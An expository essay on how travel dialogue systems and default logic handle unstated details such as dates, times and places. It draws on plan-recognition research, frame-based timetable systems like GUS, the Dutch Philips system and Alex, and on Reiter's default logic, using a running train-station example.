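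They also admit that their rules get one case wrong. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request, but "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally isn't. Both ask about the same ability, and the rules treat them the same way. To separate them, the program's ratings would have to depend on the wording as well as the speaker's likely plan.

This is a problem for any attempt to derive what people mean entirely from their goals. People seem to read particular phrases in certain ways out of habit. Perrault and Allen explained how such readings could be worked out, but they thought an efficient program would almost certainly take shortcuts through many of the steps.

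The program accepted simple English sentences and listed the requests and statements it recognised in them. Perrault and Allen say it handled all the examples in their 1980 paper, which shows that the rules can produce the intended readings. But they chose the examples themselves and give no figures for how often the program would have interpreted passengers' requests correctly at a real booth.

### The eight-fifty to Montreal

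Real passengers also ask follow-up questions. M. K. Horrigan collected conversations at an information booth in a Toronto railway station for a 1977 master's thesis. In one, a passenger says "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" and the clerk replies "Eight-fifty to Montreal. Gate seven." The passenger asks where that is, gets directions, says "OK" and thanks the clerk.

*A Plan Recognition Model for Clarification Subdialogues* (Litman and Allen, 1984) uses this conversation to extend the method. When the passenger asks "Where is it?", he or she is asking about the clerk's answer to an earlier question. This was a problem for the method because the question isn't a step in catching a train in the way that buying a ticket is.

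Their solution was to have plans about plans, which they call metaplans. One metaplan is to find out some detail that another plan needs. The program keeps the plans in a stack, with the journey at the bottom and the latest question on top. Here is how it handles the first remark:

1. The program's parser, which turns English into a formal description, reports that the passenger wants to know something about a train. It calls the train `train1` and records that it goes to Montreal and leaves at eight-fifty. It doesn't yet know what the passenger wants to know.
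2. The program recognises a question, and so a metaplan to find out some detail.
3. Someone must need that detail for something. It could be for going to a particular place at a particular time, which is a step in both boarding a train and meeting one.
4. Anyone meeting a train at this station meets one that arrives in Toronto. This train arrives in Montreal, so the program drops that plan and keeps boarding.
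5. To board, the passenger needs the departure time and place. The passenger already gave the time, so the missing detail must be the place.

The clerk can now say "Gate seven". When the passenger asks "Where is it?", the program adds another metaplan to the stack, for finding out where gate seven is. The journey at the bottom stays the same. "OK" suggests that the passenger has finished with the question on top, and "Thank you" ends the conversation.

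Litman and Allen consider an answer good enough when it leaves the passenger with a description informative enough to carry out the plan. How much information that takes depends on the plan and the person. "Gate seven" would be enough for a commuter who uses the station every day, but it wasn't enough for this passenger. The clerk may have assumed by default that people know where the gates are, but that assumption was easy to correct.

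This time the train enters at step 1 as `train1`, identified by its time and destination. But even this passenger didn't say whether "eight-fifty" meant morning or evening, today or tomorrow. Nobody at the booth was likely to be confused, and Litman and Allen say that they are ignoring all questions of time, so their account doesn't cover which one was meant. Although it hardly feels like an assumption, taking "eight-fifty" to mean the next one is still a default.

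The clerk's "Eight-fifty to Montreal" lets the passenger catch a mistake before setting off for the wrong gate, though it fills no gap in the plan because the passenger already knows it. In effect, the clerk is stating his assumption about what he heard. Levesque argues in *Task-Oriented Dialogues As A Consequence Of Joint Activity* that plan-based theories don't by themselves explain even simple conversations of this kind. On his account, confirmations and requests for clarification arise because the two people jointly intend to get something done. A clerk who shares responsibility for the outcome has a reason to check that he and the passenger are talking about the same train.

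Litman and Allen's program also has a policy on clarifying questions. If more than one interpretation survives and it is the hearer's turn to speak, the hearer must ask. If the speaker hasn't finished, the hearer can wait, because the next remark may settle which one is meant. This is sensible, but it depends only on whether the program can narrow the interpretations to one, not on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A clerk following this policy would ask about two trains leaving a minute apart from the same platform, but wouldn't ask about a train to the wrong city if his rules had left it as the only candidate.

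They also let the program store the usual readings of common indirect questions, so it no longer has to work through every step each time. The program can still take a question literally when the conversation calls for it. If a passenger first says that he needs to know where the schedule is incomplete, and then asks "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?", the program treats this as a yes-or-no question.

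Litman's thesis, *Plan Recognition and Discourse Analysis* (1985), extended this work, adding conversations with a computer operator and a Chinese cooking consultant to those from the station. She found that earlier models worked well when people kept to the structure of the task, but had trouble when they interrupted it to clarify or correct something.

### A traveller who is not leaving today

If the traveller at the desk is going on Sunday but doesn't say so, the clerk still infers correctly that she wants to board a train and needs a time and a gate. But he gives her the time and gate for the next train, the 14:10.

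The program would have no way to notice the problem. Perrault and Allen say that every statement in their logic really ought to carry a time, and that they left this out because it would make the logic more complicated. Without it, "she wants to board the train today" and "she wants to board the train on Sunday" look the same. The heuristics can't prefer one to the other if the program can't represent the difference. (Many other travel programs keep a record with slots, named blanks for details such as the date, so they can at least tell that a date is missing.)

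Adding times would let the program represent the Sunday trip, but something would still have to make the program consider that trip. The plan for boarding a train is the same at a station desk as at a travel agency, so the clerk can't use it to decide which day to assume.

The short list of goals also causes trouble. A man may ask about the Windsor train because he is seeing his mother off. He wants neither to board it nor to meet it, but the program would probably infer that he was boarding and tell him the gate, which happens to be what he needs. If he asked how long he could stay on board to help with her luggage, the same assumption would probably lead to an unhelpful answer. We could add "see someone off" to the list, but each new goal gives the clerk another way to interpret everything passengers say, so he would have to ask what they mean more often.

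Perrault and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only conversations in which two people cooperate towards one main goal and don't change the subject. They end with an example that their rules can't handle. A secretary tells a shady businessman that the tax authorities are on the phone, and he says "I'm not here." This is plainly false, but any secretary would know what he wanted. To understand him, the secretary has to see that the words are meant for a third person, the caller, whom the businessman doesn't want to help.

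Even a cooperative traveller may not know what to ask. Litman and Allen acknowledge that they assumed people's questions were appropriate to their goals, and mention that another researcher, Martha Pollack, was working without the assumption that people always know what they need to know. A traveller who has never heard of the express won't know to ask about it. A clerk who searches her plan for obstacles will find that she needs a time and a gate, but he won't think of a faster train, because nothing prevents her from boarding the slow one. To offer her the express, he would have to compare her plan with a better one that she hadn't thought of.

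### Planning together

Allen later directed the TRAINS project with Len Schubert, working on a system whose task included that comparison. Linköping University's page *Allen, James* describes TRAINS as a planning assistant that could talk with a person to create, discuss and evaluate plans for sending freight by train.

The clerk assumes that the passenger already has a plan and tries to infer it. But someone arranging a shipment may have decided only that some oranges should reach a factory by noon, and not which engine should pull them or which way it should go. In that case, the assistant can choose the engine itself. If two idle engines would both arrive in time, the user probably doesn't want to hear about the choice.

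Even when such choices look ideal for a silent default, naming the engine it has picked lets the assistant give the user a chance to object before the engine leaves. Suppose the user needs one of those engines for another shipment in the afternoon, but hasn't mentioned it because they are still talking about the oranges. A silent choice could get the oranges there by noon and leave that engine in the wrong city.

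## Default values in travel dialogue systems

Most programs that answer travellers' questions work without plan recognition, because their designers already know that the caller wants a journey. The program only has to collect the details. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, call the record of those details a *frame* and each named blank a *slot*. A frame for a flight might have slots for the two cities, the dates and the times. Each slot comes with a question the program can ask to fill it, such as "What day would you like to leave?"

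The simplest travel dialogue system asks questions until every slot is full, then looks up the travel information and reads it out. This gets tiresome when some of the user's replies are obvious, so a designer can put a default value in a slot before the conversation starts.

### GUS and NUDGE

In 1977, Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described GUS, a program that played a travel agent for people who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. Jurafsky and Martin credit GUS with establishing the design that industry used for more than 30 years.

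GUS used Palo Alto as the client's default home city, so clients didn't have to say where they were leaving from. It had no defaults for the destination, dates or times, and asked for any that the client left out. In the sample conversation, a client wants to go to San Diego on May 28. GUS asks what time the client wants to leave, and the client replies, "I must be in San Diego before 10 am." The reply doesn't give a departure time, but it fills the slot for the arrival time, which is enough to choose a flight.

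The frame also assumed a return leg. A client could replace the default home city, Palo Alto, by naming another, but someone moving to San Diego for good couldn't remove the return leg, because the designers had made it part of every trip.

NUDGE, which Ira Goldstein and Bruce Roberts built at MIT in the same year, relied on defaults much more. It took informal requests for meetings and completed them so that an ordinary scheduling program could use them. If someone asked to meet Bruce next Tuesday without saying where or for how long, for example, NUDGE filled in typical values. It stored these values in a hierarchy of frames, so a particular kind of meeting could inherit a value from meetings in general if it had none of its own. If only the user could know a value, the slot for it could have a procedure that asked the user for it.

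### From the question to the 14:10

Suppose a program at the station works this way, and at 14:05 on a Friday our traveller asks it when the train to Montreal leaves.

1. The parser turns her words into a request for a departure time, with Montreal as the destination.
2. The program opens a blank frame for a train journey and puts Montreal in the destination slot.
3. The frame inherits its defaults. The frame for enquiries at this desk supplies the station as the origin, and the frame for journeys supplies today as the date.
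4. The time slot has an attached procedure, a piece of code that runs when the program needs a value. It reads the clock and supplies 14:05 as the earliest departure.
5. Every slot now has a value, so the program has nothing to ask. It looks up the trains after 14:05 and reads out the first, the 14:10.

Allen's station program had no rule that an unspecified train is the next one. This program does default to the next train, because it searches from the current time and reads out the first result, so nobody had to write a separate rule about trains. If the database listed trains by arrival time instead, the same program would answer "14:30", because the express reaches Montreal first.

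If the traveller adds "on Sunday", the new date replaces today. But the procedure in step 4 still reads the clock, so the program searches from 14:05 on Sunday and leaves out the morning trains. The current time was a sensible default only because she seemed to be leaving today. When she changes the date, the program should also drop the default time, but it will do so only if a programmer has anticipated this case.

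### Asking for a time or assuming "now"

In the 1990s, companies and universities began to put programs like this on the telephone. *A realtime prototype of an automatic inquiry system* (Oerder and Aust, 1994) describes one from Philips that gave train connections between 1200 German cities. *Experience with the Philips automatic train timetable information system* (Aust, Oerder and colleagues, 1994) reports on the field trial in which Philips opened it to the public. The European project ARISE produced similar services. *The LIMSI ARISE system for train travel information* (Lamel, Rosset and colleagues, 1999) describes one for the main French intercity lines.

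*A Spoken Dialogue System for Public Transport Information* (Strik, Russel and colleagues, 1996) describes the Dutch version of the Philips program, which needed both stations, a date, and a departure or arrival time before it would search. If a caller said "I want to travel from Nijmegen to Amsterdam tomorrow", the program asked for the time. Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University system that gave bus times to callers in Pittsburgh, also asked people when they wanted to travel.

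Alex is an open-source system from Charles University in Prague. In the published code for its English version, which covers New York, the system searches from the current minute if the caller gives no time, and it hardly ever asks for one. If the caller hasn't yet given enough detail about either end of the journey, there is a one-in-ten chance that it will ask for a departure time before asking about the places.

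The code also has defaults for callers who give only part of a time. The table shows what it would do with a call at 21:00 on a Monday if the speech recogniser transcribes the words correctly.

| What the caller says about the time | When Alex starts its search |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Monday 21:00 |
| "Tomorrow" | Tuesday 21:00 |
| "Tomorrow morning" | Tuesday 06:00 |
| "In the evening" | Tuesday 18:00 |
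| "At ten" | Monday 22:00 |
| "At nine thirty" | Tuesday 09:30 |

"Tomorrow" causes the same problem that "Sunday" caused for the traveller. The code changes the date but keeps the current clock time, so someone who phones in the evening to plan the next day hears only about the next evening.

Two reasonable rules can together produce the wrong day for "in the evening". The first sets the time to 18:00 if the caller gives no hour. The second moves any time that has already passed to the next day. A caller who asks at 21:00 for a bus this evening therefore gets one for tomorrow evening, although buses may run for another three hours tonight.

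The last row looks like a programming mistake. When a caller gives an hour without "am" or "pm", the code is supposed to choose the next time the clock will show it, and for "at ten" it does. But it compares only the hours, so at 21:00 it treats 9:30 pm as already past and chooses 9:30 the next morning, although the caller probably wanted the bus that leaves in half an hour.

Words like "morning" also need a default, because people disagree about when morning starts and ends. Strik and colleagues found that morning ran from midnight to 10:00 in the German program. The Dutch developers changed this to 04:00 to 12:00 because people in the Netherlands usually call the hours before 04:00 night. The German range would also have excluded an 11:00 train, even if the user thought of 11:00 as morning.

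### Is "today" a good guess?

People who telephone are less likely to be leaving at once than people at the station. In *Knowledge-Combining Methodology for Dialogue Design in Spoken Language Systems*, San-Segundo, Montero and colleagues (2005) describe how they designed a timetable service for the Spanish railways. To find out what callers wanted, they first analysed transcripts of calls to human operators and recorded how each caller gave the departure date.

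| Departure date | Callers |
|---|---|
| Today | 25.0% |
| Tomorrow | 15.6% |
| Another day this week | 17.2% |
| Later this month | 9.4% |
| Another month | 4.7% |
| No date given | 28.1% |

"Today" was the most common date callers gave, but only 35% of those who gave a date were travelling that day (25.0 out of 71.9). Even if callers who gave no date were just as likely to be travelling that day, a system that assumed "today" for them would be wrong about two times out of three.

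Many of the others had no date in mind. San-Segundo and colleagues say that people in Spain often phoned for general information before they had decided when to go. So the argument that the caller "would have said so" fails here. She left out the date because she didn't know it yet, not because it was obvious. San-Segundo and colleagues mention "today" as a possible default, but also suggest giving the times for several days, such as one weekday and one weekend day.

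When a caller didn't give a time, the human operators asked for the date but not the hour, then offered several trains and let the caller choose. The researchers tried this with 15 people who thought they were talking to a machine. About 57% preferred to hear three trains at a time, while 21% preferred one and 21% preferred two. The final system offered three trains and gave the type, departure time and arrival time of each. The traveller to Montreal would have heard about the express this way.

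Callers also make assumptions about the system. When the simulated system asked for the arrival city first, callers assumed it already knew which city they were calling from, and were confused when it then asked for the departure city. The recogniser understood only 60% of their answers to that question, compared with 75.6% when the system asked it first.

### Repeating a value so that the caller can correct it

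The Dutch program repeated the cities and day when it asked for the missing time: "At what time do you want to travel from Nijmegen to Amsterdam tomorrow?" A caller who heard a wrong city or day could correct it at once, for instance by saying "No, I want to travel the day after tomorrow."

In *implicit confirmation*, the program repeats a value while moving on to something else. In *explicit confirmation*, it stops to ask "Is that correct?" Jurafsky and Martin say that explicit confirmation makes errors easier to correct, because the caller only has to say no, but is slow and awkward.

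Implicit confirmation works for defaults too. Suppose a caller to a bus program in Pittsburgh says "Forbes" but gives no time, and the program replies, "Buses from Forbes leaving now. Where are you going?" The program may have misheard "Forbes", and it has assumed "now". The caller can correct either one in the same way. If she says "No, at six", the program gets the right time before it looks anything up. If both are right, she can answer the question, and the confirmation has added only about a second.

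If a caller didn't object to the values right away, the Dutch program treated them as correct, and she could no longer change them. This protected correct values from later recognition errors, but a caller who was thinking about the question and missed a mistake in the words before it was stuck with that mistake.

People sometimes miss chances to correct a mistake, even when the program asks directly. In a Linguistic Data Consortium transcript of a call to a flight-booking demonstration by the research institute SRI, the caller asks for a trip from Baltimore's airport to Atlanta. The speech recogniser gets "Atlanta" right but adds "to Portland" at the end. The program asks about the airline, the day and the time without mentioning either city. It then reads back the whole trip, from Baltimore to Portland on Southwest Airlines on July 17 around 9 am, and asks whether this is right. The caller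 says yes, then repeats it because the program didn't recognise the first answer.

This mistake didn't involve a default, and someone trying out a demonstration may not have cared much about the destination. But the system listed the wrong city alongside four correct details, several questions after the mistake. The mistake would have been easier to catch in a question like "What day do you want to fly to Portland?"

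Objecting doesn't always help either, because the program may not recognise the objection. Jurafsky and Martin report that corrections are harder for a machine to understand than ordinary sentences, because frustrated people speak louder and stretch their words. The German program that Strik and colleagues started from could recognise only 7 ways of saying no. The developers increased this to 18 in the Dutch program after people had tried a typed version of it.

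### Why defaults escape confirmation

Programs often use the speech recogniser's confidence score to decide what to confirm. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with four levels of confidence. The program rejects input at the lowest level, confirms the next level explicitly and the one above it implicitly, and accepts the highest without confirmation. This works for words the caller said, but a default has no recognition score because nobody said it, so a program that uses only these scores has no basis for confirming it.

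Alex similarly repeats values that have changed because of something the caller just said. When no one has mentioned a time, the program works out the current minute just before the search and never stores it in a slot, so it has no value to repeat. Its weather answers are better in this respect because they include "now" when the caller gives no time.

Alex tells a caller what time a bus departs, but not the date. The time is often enough to identify the bus. At 2:05 PM, for example, a caller who hears "2:10 PM" knows that this is the next one. But when there are no more services that day, the caller can't tell from the time alone that the bus leaves on a later day.

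Alex's reply gives a time but not a day, which can mislead a caller when the next bus isn't until tomorrow. Suppose she calls at 23:50, five minutes after the last bus. Alex searches from 23:50, and its route service may return the first bus of the morning. The caller hears "5:10 AM" and can probably work out that this means tomorrow. But suppose she calls at 5:00 on a Sunday, when the 5:10 doesn't run. If the route service returns Monday's bus, she again hears "5:10 AM" and hurries out to the stop. If she had asked how long she had to wait, Alex would have told her 24 hours and 10 minutes. The clerk in Perrault and colleagues' example avoids this problem by saying that there won't be a train until tomorrow.

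### "Tomorrow" at half past midnight

Adding the date to every answer would help the Sunday caller, but the program also has to use the same current day as the caller. Strik and colleagues point out that a Dutch caller who says "tomorrow" between midnight and 4:00 usually means the calendar day that has already begun. Someone still up at 00:30 on Tuesday who asks for a train "tomorrow at nine" wants to leave on Tuesday morning. The Dutch program therefore took "tomorrow" to mean the current date during those four hours. Alex always adds a day to the calendar date, so it would search for a train on Wednesday.

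Implicit confirmation doesn't expose a misunderstanding about the date if the program repeats the caller's own word. A caller who hears "At what time do you want to travel tomorrow?" can't tell that the program has recorded a different day. The program would have to name the day, as in "on Tuesday", for the caller to notice the error.

Boves, Herberts and colleagues (1996), in *Localization and field test of a Dutch train time table information system*, explain that days in the Dutch railway timetable ran from 4:00 to 3:59 the next morning. A train that left at 00:45 on Tuesday was therefore in Monday's timetable. If a caller asked for it at 00:30 and the program used the date on the computer's clock, it would look in Tuesday's timetable and find the 00:45 train that left a day later. The German program never had this problem because its timetable days began at midnight, as the computer's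 did. The Dutch developers had to review every rule for interpreting times and dates.

### Two stops with the same name

Callers can under-specify places in the same way as times. Suppose two towns, Ashford and Burley, both have a stop called Market Street, and a caller asks Alex for a bus from Market Street to the hospital. The program first checks which towns have stops with those names.

Suppose a caller asks to go from Market Street to the hospital without naming a town. If only Ashford has a stop called "hospital", the program fills in Ashford as the destination town. Two towns have a Market Street, but one of them is Ashford, so the program assumes the journey starts there too. If both stop names exist in several towns, the program looks for a town that has both and uses it if there is exactly one. Otherwise, it asks the caller for the town.

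Assuming that both ends of a journey are in the same town is a sensible default, since most bus journeys are local. But a caller in Burley who wants to visit someone in the Ashford hospital will get a bus that runs only within Ashford. Alex confirms a town it has inferred from a stop's name only if the two ends of the journey are in different towns. Here it has put both ends in Ashford, so it tells the caller that the bus leaves from Market Street, the stop she named, without mentioning the town.

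Confirming the town only when a trip starts and ends in different towns keeps the replies short, and most callers don't want to hear which town they are in. But it means the program doesn't confirm the town in the one case where it has assumed that both ends are in the same town and could be wrong.

### When the program misses a word

A default can also hide a recognition error. Suppose a caller says "to Montreal at five", and a passing lorry drowns out the last two words. The Dutch program would ask for the missing time. The caller might be a little annoyed at having to repeat "five", but she would get the right train. A program that assumes "now" would tell her about the 14:10, and its record would look the same as if she had never mentioned a time.

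Filling in a default time saves a question when the caller leaves out the time. But if the caller gave a time and the system missed it, the caller loses the chance to repeat it. The more often a system fills slots by default, the fewer of these errors it will detect.

A journalist trying out a travel assistant from the company Hipmunk asked for a place to stay in Fort Lauderdale "for Nov 16 thru 19", and the assistant suggested hotels for the night of the 16th only, according to PhocusWire's *Hipmunk now helps plan trips using its AI*. The assistant may have understood the first date, missed the second and assumed a stay of one night. This is a guess, because PhocusWire doesn't give the cause, but a program without a default length of stay would have had to ask how many nights the journalist wanted.

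The assistant was more cautious with another request, for a flight from San Francisco to London "in July". It detected that "July" wasn't a full date, replied that it was confused, and repeated its interpretation of the request. It answered the hotel request because it had enough to produce an answer.

### Errors that the usual measures don't count

Engineers often use the *slot error rate* to measure how well a program fills its slots. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the number of slots the program wrongly added, left out or changed, divided by the number it should have filled from the sentence.

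If a caller says "to Montreal at five", there are two slots to find, the destination and the time. A program that misses the time has an error rate of 50% for that sentence. If another caller wants to go on Sunday but says only "to Montreal", the destination is the only slot to find. The program finds it, so its error rate is zero even though it tells her about a train that leaves on the wrong day.

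The task success rate, the percentage of calls in which the program did what the user wanted, can reveal a wrong default only if someone knows what the user wanted. If the engineers give test callers a script that includes the date, the callers will probably say the date, and the default won't be tested. If real callers use the system for their own plans, the engineers have to ask them afterwards what they wanted or count an answered question as a success.

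People from the university rated San-Segundo and colleagues' Spanish system 3.9 out of 5, and their calls lasted 205 seconds on average. People from the railway company rated it 2.1, although it resolved 57.8% of their calls in an average of 185 seconds. These figures don't separate failures caused by defaults from those with other causes, such as misheard cities or callers giving up. A call could easily be counted as a success even if the caller wrote down today's times and later decided to travel on Sunday.

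## "Unless told otherwise" as a rule of logic

The travel programs filled an empty slot with a default because a programmer had coded them to. In the late 1970s, computer scientists began to work out general rules for when a program may adopt a default and when it must give it up. The best-known set is default logic, which Raymond Reiter of the University of British Columbia described in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979).

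To do without such a logic, a programmer would have to write every exception into an ordinary rule, and each exception would have to be ruled out before the rule could be applied. Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, gives the example of a rule that he takes the bus to work. He would have to list every possible obstacle, such as strikes and icy streets, and establish every morning that none of them was present. The checks could take so long that he missed his lecture. Under a similar rule about "the train", a clerk would have to ask the traveller whether she had a reservation, whether she could reach the platform and whether she was going on Sunday before he could mention the 14:10.

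### A rule with three parts

Reiter's rules avoid this by treating exceptions differently from other conditions. Each rule has a *prerequisite*, which the clerk must know to be true, a *justification*, which only has to be consistent with what he knows, and a *conclusion*, which he may then add to his beliefs. Here is the rule for the next train:

| Part | Next-train rule |
|---|---|
| Prerequisite | She has asked about the train, and this is the next one to depart |
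| Justification | This is her train |
| Conclusion | This is her train |

"Her train" here means the one the clerk should tell her about. The rule is *normal* because its justification and conclusion are the same. The clerk doesn't have to prove the justification, as long as he can't prove it false.

This test is stricter than checking whether a slot is empty. In an earlier paper, *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter discusses a travel system that assumes people live in Palo Alto, as GUS did. Suppose the system has no home city on record for John Doe, but knows where his employer is and that people live in the same city as their employer. It can work out where he lives, so it shouldn't assume Palo Alto. A traveller who says she is going to Montreal for the Sunday market hasn't filled the date slot, but she has given the clerk enough information to fill it.

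The clerk's aim is to reach an *extension*, a stable set of conclusions. It contains the facts, whatever follows from them, and the conclusions of the default rules he has used. No other rule may still be waiting to be applied, and the justification of every rule he used must still be consistent with everything he now believes. Antoniou finds extensions by keeping one list of what the reasoner believes and another of what must not turn out to be true. At 14:05, it works like this:

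1. The clerk starts with the facts. She has asked about the train to Montreal, the 14:10 is the next to depart, and exactly one train is hers.
2. The prerequisite holds, and nothing he knows implies that the 14:10 isn't hers. He applies the rule and adds "the 14:10 is hers" to his beliefs. On the other list he writes "the 14:10 isn't hers".
3. Since only one train is hers, it follows that the 14:30 and the 17:00 aren't.
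4. No rules are left to apply, and nothing on the second list has appeared among his beliefs. He has reached an extension, and here it is the only one.

Reiter proved that a set of normal rules always has at least one extension. A set that includes other rules may have none. For example, if a rule's conclusion contradicts its own justification, the rule has to be used when it applies, but its conclusion then has to be withdrawn because the justification no longer holds.

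### "I can't walk fast"

The traveller now adds, "I can't walk fast." If the clerk also knows that a slow walker can't reach the 14:10 in time, and that a train she can't reach isn't hers, he can prove that the 14:10 isn't hers. The rule's justification is then inconsistent with what he knows, so the rule doesn't apply. When he works out the extension again, it no longer includes "the 14:10 is hers."

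The rule covers only the next train to depart, so he can't use it to decide which later train to name. He could add a rule that if the 14:10 isn't her train, the 14:30 is, unless something rules that out too. Or he could change the prerequisite to "the next train she can reach", but then he would need to know which trains she can reach. He would usually infer this from another default, that people can walk to the platform in five minutes.

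All this depends on facts connecting her walking speed to the platform. If a program recorded only that she can't walk fast, it would go on recommending the 14:10, because nothing it could prove would contradict the default. Any clerk would understand that she had said otherwise, but the program couldn't recognize her statement as an exception.

An exception may have exceptions. McCarthy, in *Common Sense Reasoning*, describes someone who knows that a friend has a car and decides to ask for a lift. He drops the idea when he learns that the car is being repaired, then returns to it when he hears that the car will be ready in half an hour. Likewise, if a porter offers our traveller a ride on an electric cart, the clerk should go back to the 14:10. He can do this only if "slow walkers can't reach it in time" is also a default. I wrote it above as a fact, which the cart would contradict.

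Reiter's earlier paper also considers how a program can undo the consequences of a default. A travel consultant program assumes that its client is starting from Palo Alto and plans a whole trip, then learns that she is starting from Los Angeles. It should replan the first leg, and perhaps the last, but leave the rest alone. Reiter suggested storing each conclusion with the defaults it depends on, so that the program can delete whatever relied on a default that has failed. If the timetable program that went on searching from 14:05 after the traveller said "on Sunday" had recorded that the time depended on her leaving today, it would have dropped the time along with that assumption.

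### Two rules and two trains

The 14:10 leaves first, but the 14:30 express arrives first. Suppose the clerk has a normal rule for each:

- **Departure rule:** her train is the next to depart, unless something rules it out.
- **Arrival rule:** her train is the first to arrive, unless something rules it out.

If he starts with the departure rule, he concludes that the 14:10 is hers. The 14:30 therefore isn't, so he can't apply the arrival rule. If he starts with the arrival rule, he concludes that the 14:30 is hers and can't apply the departure rule. Both results are stable, so there are two extensions.

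| | Starting with departure | Starting with arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Is the 14:10 hers? | Yes | No |
| Is the 14:30 hers? | No | Yes |
| Is the 17:00 hers? | No | No |

He can't simply leave both rules unused, because a set of beliefs isn't an extension while a rule still applies to it.

*Defaults* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) describes two ways to proceed. A *credulous* reasoner picks one extension arbitrarily. The timetable program did much the same when its answer depended on how the database happened to be sorted. A *skeptical* reasoner believes only what all the extensions share. A skeptical clerk would conclude that the 17:00 isn't her train and that one of the other two is. He could then mention both trains or ask which she prefers, but he couldn't yet sell her a ticket.

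Even the skeptical conclusion may be too strong. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński discuss a well-known example in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* about Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker. Most Republicans are hawks and most Quakers are doves, so one extension makes him a hawk and the other a dove. But we know in advance that at least one of the rules fails for him, and he may be neither. They think it more rational to apply neither rule. The clerk is in a similar position, because the next train to leave is also the first to arrive on most days, and he may have learned both rules from the same satisfied travellers. He has much less experience of days when the rules disagree, so he can't rule out the 17:00 just because each rule selects an earlier train.

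The clerk could also rank the rules, for example by adding a condition to the justification of the weaker one. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that normal rules which seem fine separately can lead to odd conclusions together. In an example Antoniou gives, high-school dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, so it follows by default that Bill, a dropout, is employed. To prevent this, we can apply the second rule only when it is also consistent to assume that the adult isn't a dropout. The clerk could similarly change the departure rule so that it applies only if he can assume that no later train arrives sooner. Today one does, so only the arrival rule applies and he names the 14:30.

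Brachman and Levesque point out that this method requires considering every possible interaction between the defaults. A clerk who adds a rule about cheap fares may have to change the rules about departure and arrival.

Some rankings have an obvious basis. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, proposes preferring the answer that rests on more specific knowledge, so a rule about travellers with bicycles should override a rule about travellers in general. This doesn't help with the Montreal trains, because both rules apply to the same travellers. To rank those two rules, the clerk has to know something about what travellers want. Csinger (1991), in *Implementing a Normative Theory of Communication in a Framework for Default Reasoning*, used default rules to infer a user's beliefs from what she typed, but still listed multiple extensions among the remaining problems.

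### "If it were otherwise, I would know"

So far, the clerk has treated the traveller's silence as a lack of evidence against his default. If he reasons that "she would have said so", he goes further and treats her silence as evidence for the default. Two other kinds of reasoning use missing information as evidence in this way.

The *closed-world assumption* is that anything a database doesn't list or imply is false. In Reiter's example, if an airline schedule shows no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, we conclude that there isn't one. The airline has far too many unconnected pairs of cities to list them all. The assumption works only if the schedule is complete. If nobody knew whether Air Canada flew directly from Vancouver to Chicago, we would still conclude from the missing entry that it didn't.

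A clerk can safely use this assumption with his timetable. If the timetable shows no 14:20 to Montreal, there is no 14:20. Applying the assumption to the traveller's request is riskier. Suppose she says she is going at the weekend. The clerk can't prove she is going on Saturday, so he concludes that she isn't. He can't prove Sunday either, so he rules that out, which contradicts what she told him. Brachman and Levesque describe this problem with "either-or" facts, and one solution is to exempt such facts from the assumption.

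*Autoepistemic* reasoning is reasoning about one's own beliefs. A man who has never heard that he has an older brother concludes that he doesn't have one, because he would know if he did. In *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, Moore (1985) developed a logic for an ideally rational agent that reasons this way. In this logic, the clerk can use "I believe that she is going on Sunday" in an argument, just like "she is going on Sunday".

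"She would have said so" fits this pattern if we add a premise about conversation:

1. If she were going on Sunday, she would have said so.
2. If she had said so, I would know that she was going on Sunday.
3. I don't know that she is going on Sunday.
4. So she isn't.

Moore's logic covers the last three steps, but the first has to come from elsewhere, such as Grice's account of cooperation. McCarthy's bird-cage convention also supplies it, as long as the customer knows about the exception and can see that it matters.

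The traveller has never heard of the express, so "if she preferred the express, she would have said so" is false. With Moore's logic, a programmer can include the premise about Sunday and leave out the one about the express. A closed-world assumption covering everything she might want would treat her silence about each the same way and conclude that she doesn't want a faster train. We could limit the assumption to things she knows about, but then someone would still have to make the same judgement about each topic.

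Reiter's rules don't record why a default is reasonable. "Assume today unless something rules it out" could be based on frequency, convention or caution. Antoniou gives the presumption of innocence as an example of caution. A court assumes the accused is innocent, even if this isn't the most probable conclusion, because wrongly assuming guilt could be disastrous.

Denecker and colleagues argue that Reiter's rules are really autoepistemic statements and don't mean the same as "most A's are B's". The difference shows when the clerk is wrong. Suppose a traveller was going on Sunday but didn't mention it. It may still be true that most people who ask at the desk are leaving today. But "if she were going on Sunday, I would know" was false, and if the clerk relied on it, he has learned that people don't always mention things he expects them to.

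### Default rules for speaking and believing

The clerk also has to predict what the traveller will believe after he answers. If he says "platform 4", she will usually believe that the train leaves from there, but not if she thinks he is joking or if she has just seen the train at another platform. Perrault, who had worked with Allen on the station clerk, used Reiter's rules to describe this. Perrault's *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse* explains that people conventionally use certain sentences to convey certain beliefs, but that a speaker doesn't have to hold those beliefs, as in irony or a lie.

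He worked out the details in *An Application of Default Logic to Speech Act Theory*. In 1988, Appelt and Konolige, in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, summarised his theory and criticised it. These are the main rules:

- **Declarative:** by default, someone who states something believes it.
- **Belief transfer:** by default, if I believe that you believe something, I believe it too.
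- **Persistence:** people go on believing what they believed before. This rule has no exceptions.

People can also apply the default rules to each other's reasoning. When the clerk says "platform 4", the traveller infers that he believes it, and then she believes it herself. If he is lying and she doesn't notice, she reasons the same way. The clerk doesn't come to believe his own lie, because his existing belief that the train leaves from somewhere else stops him from adopting hers.

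But suppose the clerk has no idea which platform it is and says "platform 4" to keep the queue moving. He expects the traveller to believe him, and by belief transfer, his belief that she believes it leads him to believe it too. Appelt and Konolige object that, under Perrault's theory, a speaker can convince himself of any unsupported claim just by stating it. The liar's contrary belief prevented this, but this clerk only remembers that he didn't believe the claim a moment ago, which doesn't contradict believing it now.

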